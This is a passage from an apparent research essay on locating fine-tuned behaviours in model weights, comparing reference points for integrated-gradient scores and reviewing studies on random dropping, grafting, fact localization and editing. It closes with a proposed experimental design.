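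A short calculation shows why that conclusion is too strong. Assume that F is close to linear over the range of these edits, and let sᵢ be the score of weight i. On average, DARE then preserves the total exactly, because the enlarged changes make up for the missing ones. The spread around that average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i s_i^2}\,.$$

If n weights share the total equally, the typical error is √(p/((1−p)n)) of the total. If p is 0.9 and ten weights matter, the error is 95%, so DARE would usually fail. If 8,500 weights matter, the error is about 3%. DARE's success therefore rules out a behaviour that depends on a handful of weights, but not one that depends on a few thousand out of billions.

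The dropped changes also contributed to the models' performance. When Yu and colleagues dropped 30% or 40% of the changes without enlarging the rest, the models became noticeably worse. The surviving changes have to be enlarged to compensate for the missing ones. Restoring a short list of weights involves no such compensation, and Xie and colleagues found that restoring a random 1% had almost no effect, so a large effect from a chosen 1% is still informative.

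Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tested what makes random dropping so harmless. They wrote the effect of any edit to the fine-tuning difference as an integral of gradients along the path from the unedited model to the edited one, the same integral that gives the scores here. They then split the changes into two groups, multiplied one group by k and the other by a compensating factor, and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems:

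| How they grouped the changes | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.35% | 76.19% | 75.89% | 75.59% |
| By sign of the change | 74.15% | 76.04% | 75.59% | 74.83% |
| By sign of change times gradient | 0.0% | 26.76% | 0.15% | 0.0% |

Halving a random group of fine-tuning changes had no effect, but a 10% adjustment guided by gradients ruined the model. So the individual changes are far from interchangeable. Their small effects add up in a coordinated edit instead of cancelling as they do in a random one.

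This is a good reply to the claim that the difference is mere redundancy, but it isn't evidence that gradients can be used to distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. With k above 1, the edit strengthened the changes that were helpful according to the gradient and weakened the others. This should have lowered the loss, but accuracy collapsed. Editing all the weights at once evidently moves them outside the range where the gradient is accurate.

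### Grafting a small part of the difference

Grafting provides direct evidence that a small part of the difference can produce a behaviour. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they searched for a set of weights whose fine-tuned values would enable the base model to do the task when copied into it. The search started from the weights that had changed most and took 100 steps of gradient descent on the grafted model's loss. They limited the set to 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500.

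The results below are averages over the tasks for the larger of two training-set sizes. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

| Tasks | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two sentences | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

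The grafted models kept nearly all the accuracy and were much better calibrated, so the other 99.99% of the changes mostly made the model overconfident. This overconfidence is part of the fine-tuning difference but not part of the skill. A behaviour score based on the training loss would mix the overconfidence with the skill, since the loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy.

The weights that moved furthest made much worse grafts than the optimized sets at this size, which agrees with what Xie and colleagues found for images. When one model learned several tasks together, the sets for different tasks barely overlapped, though intuitively similar tasks overlapped more.

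However, Panigrahi and colleagues found these small sets in models trained with plain gradient descent but not in models trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adding a small penalty on the total movement of the weights during AdamW training restored them. Developers of large language models usually train with optimizers of the Adam family, so a behaviour in such a model may not sit in a few thousand weights. Integrated gradients would still rank the weights even if the behaviour were spread evenly over the network.

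Nief and colleagues used grafting to study facts. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on invented films, to teach them facts such as which two actors had starred together. They then prompted each model with one actor's name and checked whether the other was among its five most likely next tokens. Their method can switch between base and fine-tuned weights at each token. It recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy when it used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer, and almost none when it used them everywhere except those two places. In a less controlled test, with Gemma fine-tuned on articles about twenty recent films, the same two places were again enough.

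A single score per weight does not show this pattern. A language model uses each weight at every token, and the weight's gradient is the sum of one term per token. We can therefore split the score by token, and the parts still add up to F(θ) − F(θ′). For facts like these, the split scores would probably be more informative than the totals.

In some cases, fine-tuned weights at just one of the two places were enough. When either set of weights is enough, restoring and grafting can give different results. Suppose F = a + b − ab, with a and b both 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. F rises from 0 to 1, and either weight alone can produce the whole rise. Grafting a into the base model raises F to 1, but restoring a to 0 in the fine-tuned model leaves F at 1, because b is still 1. Integrated gradients gives each weight ½. A researcher who only restored weights one at a time would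 conclude that neither matters.

The base and fine-tuned models differ in more than the facts, because fine-tuning also taught the sentence format. To control for this, Nief and colleagues trained a second model on the same kind of text but with the actors in one order only. Language models that learn "A starred with B" generally fail to complete "B starred with", so this model had learned the format but not the answers. They grafted parts of the fully trained model into it at the last token. For Gemma and Llama, grafting the feedforward layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network recovered most of the accuracy.

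This suggests that, for some purposes, a model given the same fine-tuning without the behaviour in question is a better reference than the base model. Whatever the two runs have in common then cancels from the total. Xie and colleagues achieved something similar by subtracting scores for other kinds of image damage, which requires a second set of inputs but no second model. A control model requires another training run, and random differences between the two runs would add some noise to the scores.

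### Finding a behaviour and editing it

People often want to locate a behaviour because they plan to change it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned in pretraining. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a new, false answer.

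Edits did not work best where tracing found the fact, so its location was not a useful guide to editing. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative. Tracing did not help much even in predicting how well a fact could be erased or strengthened. It explained about 3% more of the variation in the most favourable variant, which Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

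The likely reason is that an edit can succeed at many layers. The edits had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. If so, knowing which layers store a fact helps little in choosing where to write a new one.

Causal tracing locates activations, and these facts came from pretraining, so the study doesn't directly test scores from a base reference. Its lesson still partly applies to them. Restoring weights to their base values undoes the changes that were scored, so the location matches the edit. But a new edit, such as training the model to refuse another kind of request, is a different change, and the scores for the old one may not show where to make it. Xie and colleagues did find that retraining at high-scoring positions worked better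 than retraining at random ones, but not as well as retraining every filter.

### The reference inside each test

Every test of a ranking replaces the weights it removes with other values, and those values are a second reference. Researchers rarely discuss this choice, although it can determine which scores look best.

In the gate example, suppose one researcher scores g and h from zero weights and checks the scores by setting each to zero. F falls from 5 to 0 both times, which seems to confirm the equal scores of 2.5. Another researcher scores them from the base model and checks by restoring each to its base value. Restoring g lowers F to 0 and restoring h does nothing, which seems to confirm the scores of 5 and 0. Each check supports the scores that use the same reference, so neither can show which reference was right.

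| Test | Value that replaces a weight | Reference it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | Zero | Zero weights |
| Rewinding weights | Their values before training | Random initialization |
| Restoring weights | Their base values | Base model |
| Grafting weights | Base values for all the other weights | Base model |

The effect is large in real models. Panigrahi and colleagues needed only 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights to do the task when all the others had their base values. When they set the others to zero, the model could not do the task even with 90% of its weights kept. Tests on activations also require choosing replacement values. For instance, Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with average outputs.

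Yu and colleagues came close to comparing several references on one programming model, WizardCoder-Python-13B. Its real base is a version of Code Llama, and most of its weights lie within 0.0002 of that base. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code and related text. When Yu and colleagues measured the changes from Llama 2 instead, dropping 10% of them lowered the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 to 0. Dropping 10% of the weights themselves, which amounts to measuring from zero, also lowered the score to 0.

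They conclude from the tests with zero as the reference point that fine-tuning unlocks abilities rather than adding them, but the tests can't show that. Deleting a tenth of the weights would also break a model that had learned programming entirely during fine-tuning, because it would still need its other weights to read the question. The comparison does show how much the results of an experiment on the same target can depend on the reference point.

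### A fair comparison of references

None of the experiments described so far compared integrated gradients computed from different references for the same trained model. Yu and colleagues dropped weights at random, without scoring them, and Shin and colleagues compared subtracted matrices without a behaviour score. Arora and colleagues compared methods, but always from the same reference.

A fair experiment would need a model in which the answer is known. An engineer could start from a small network, save its random initial weights, and pretrain it. One copy would then learn a new behaviour with only a few chosen layers free to change. In a second copy, the base model would already have the ability, and fine-tuning would only have to switch it on. The first copy has a known location for the change, and the second has separate locations for the gate and the ability. The rest of the design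 could run as follows:

1. Use the same target, inputs, behaviour score and groups of weights for every reference: zero, the saved initialization, the base model, and a control model that had similar fine-tuning without the behaviour.
2. Increase the number of steps for each reference until the scores add up to the change in F.
3. Include a random ranking, a ranking by size of change and a learned mask, so that a good result has something to beat.
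4. Test every ranking with every replacement value, and not only with the one that matches its reference.
5. Measure other abilities on separate data, and repeat everything for several training runs.

The interesting comparisons would be those in which the scores and the test use different references. If base scores predicted the effect of deleting weights better than zero scores did, a shared reference could not be the reason. The same would hold if zero scores better predicted the effect of restoring weights.

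Weights that fine-tuning left unchanged all score zero when the base model is the reference, and restoring them to their base values has no effect, so neither the scores nor the matching test can rank them. In the copy with the gate, these should include the weights that hold the ability. A comparison limited to changed weights would leave them out and favour the base reference, while one that included unchanged weights would penalize that reference for weights it cannot score. The results of both comparisons should be reported.
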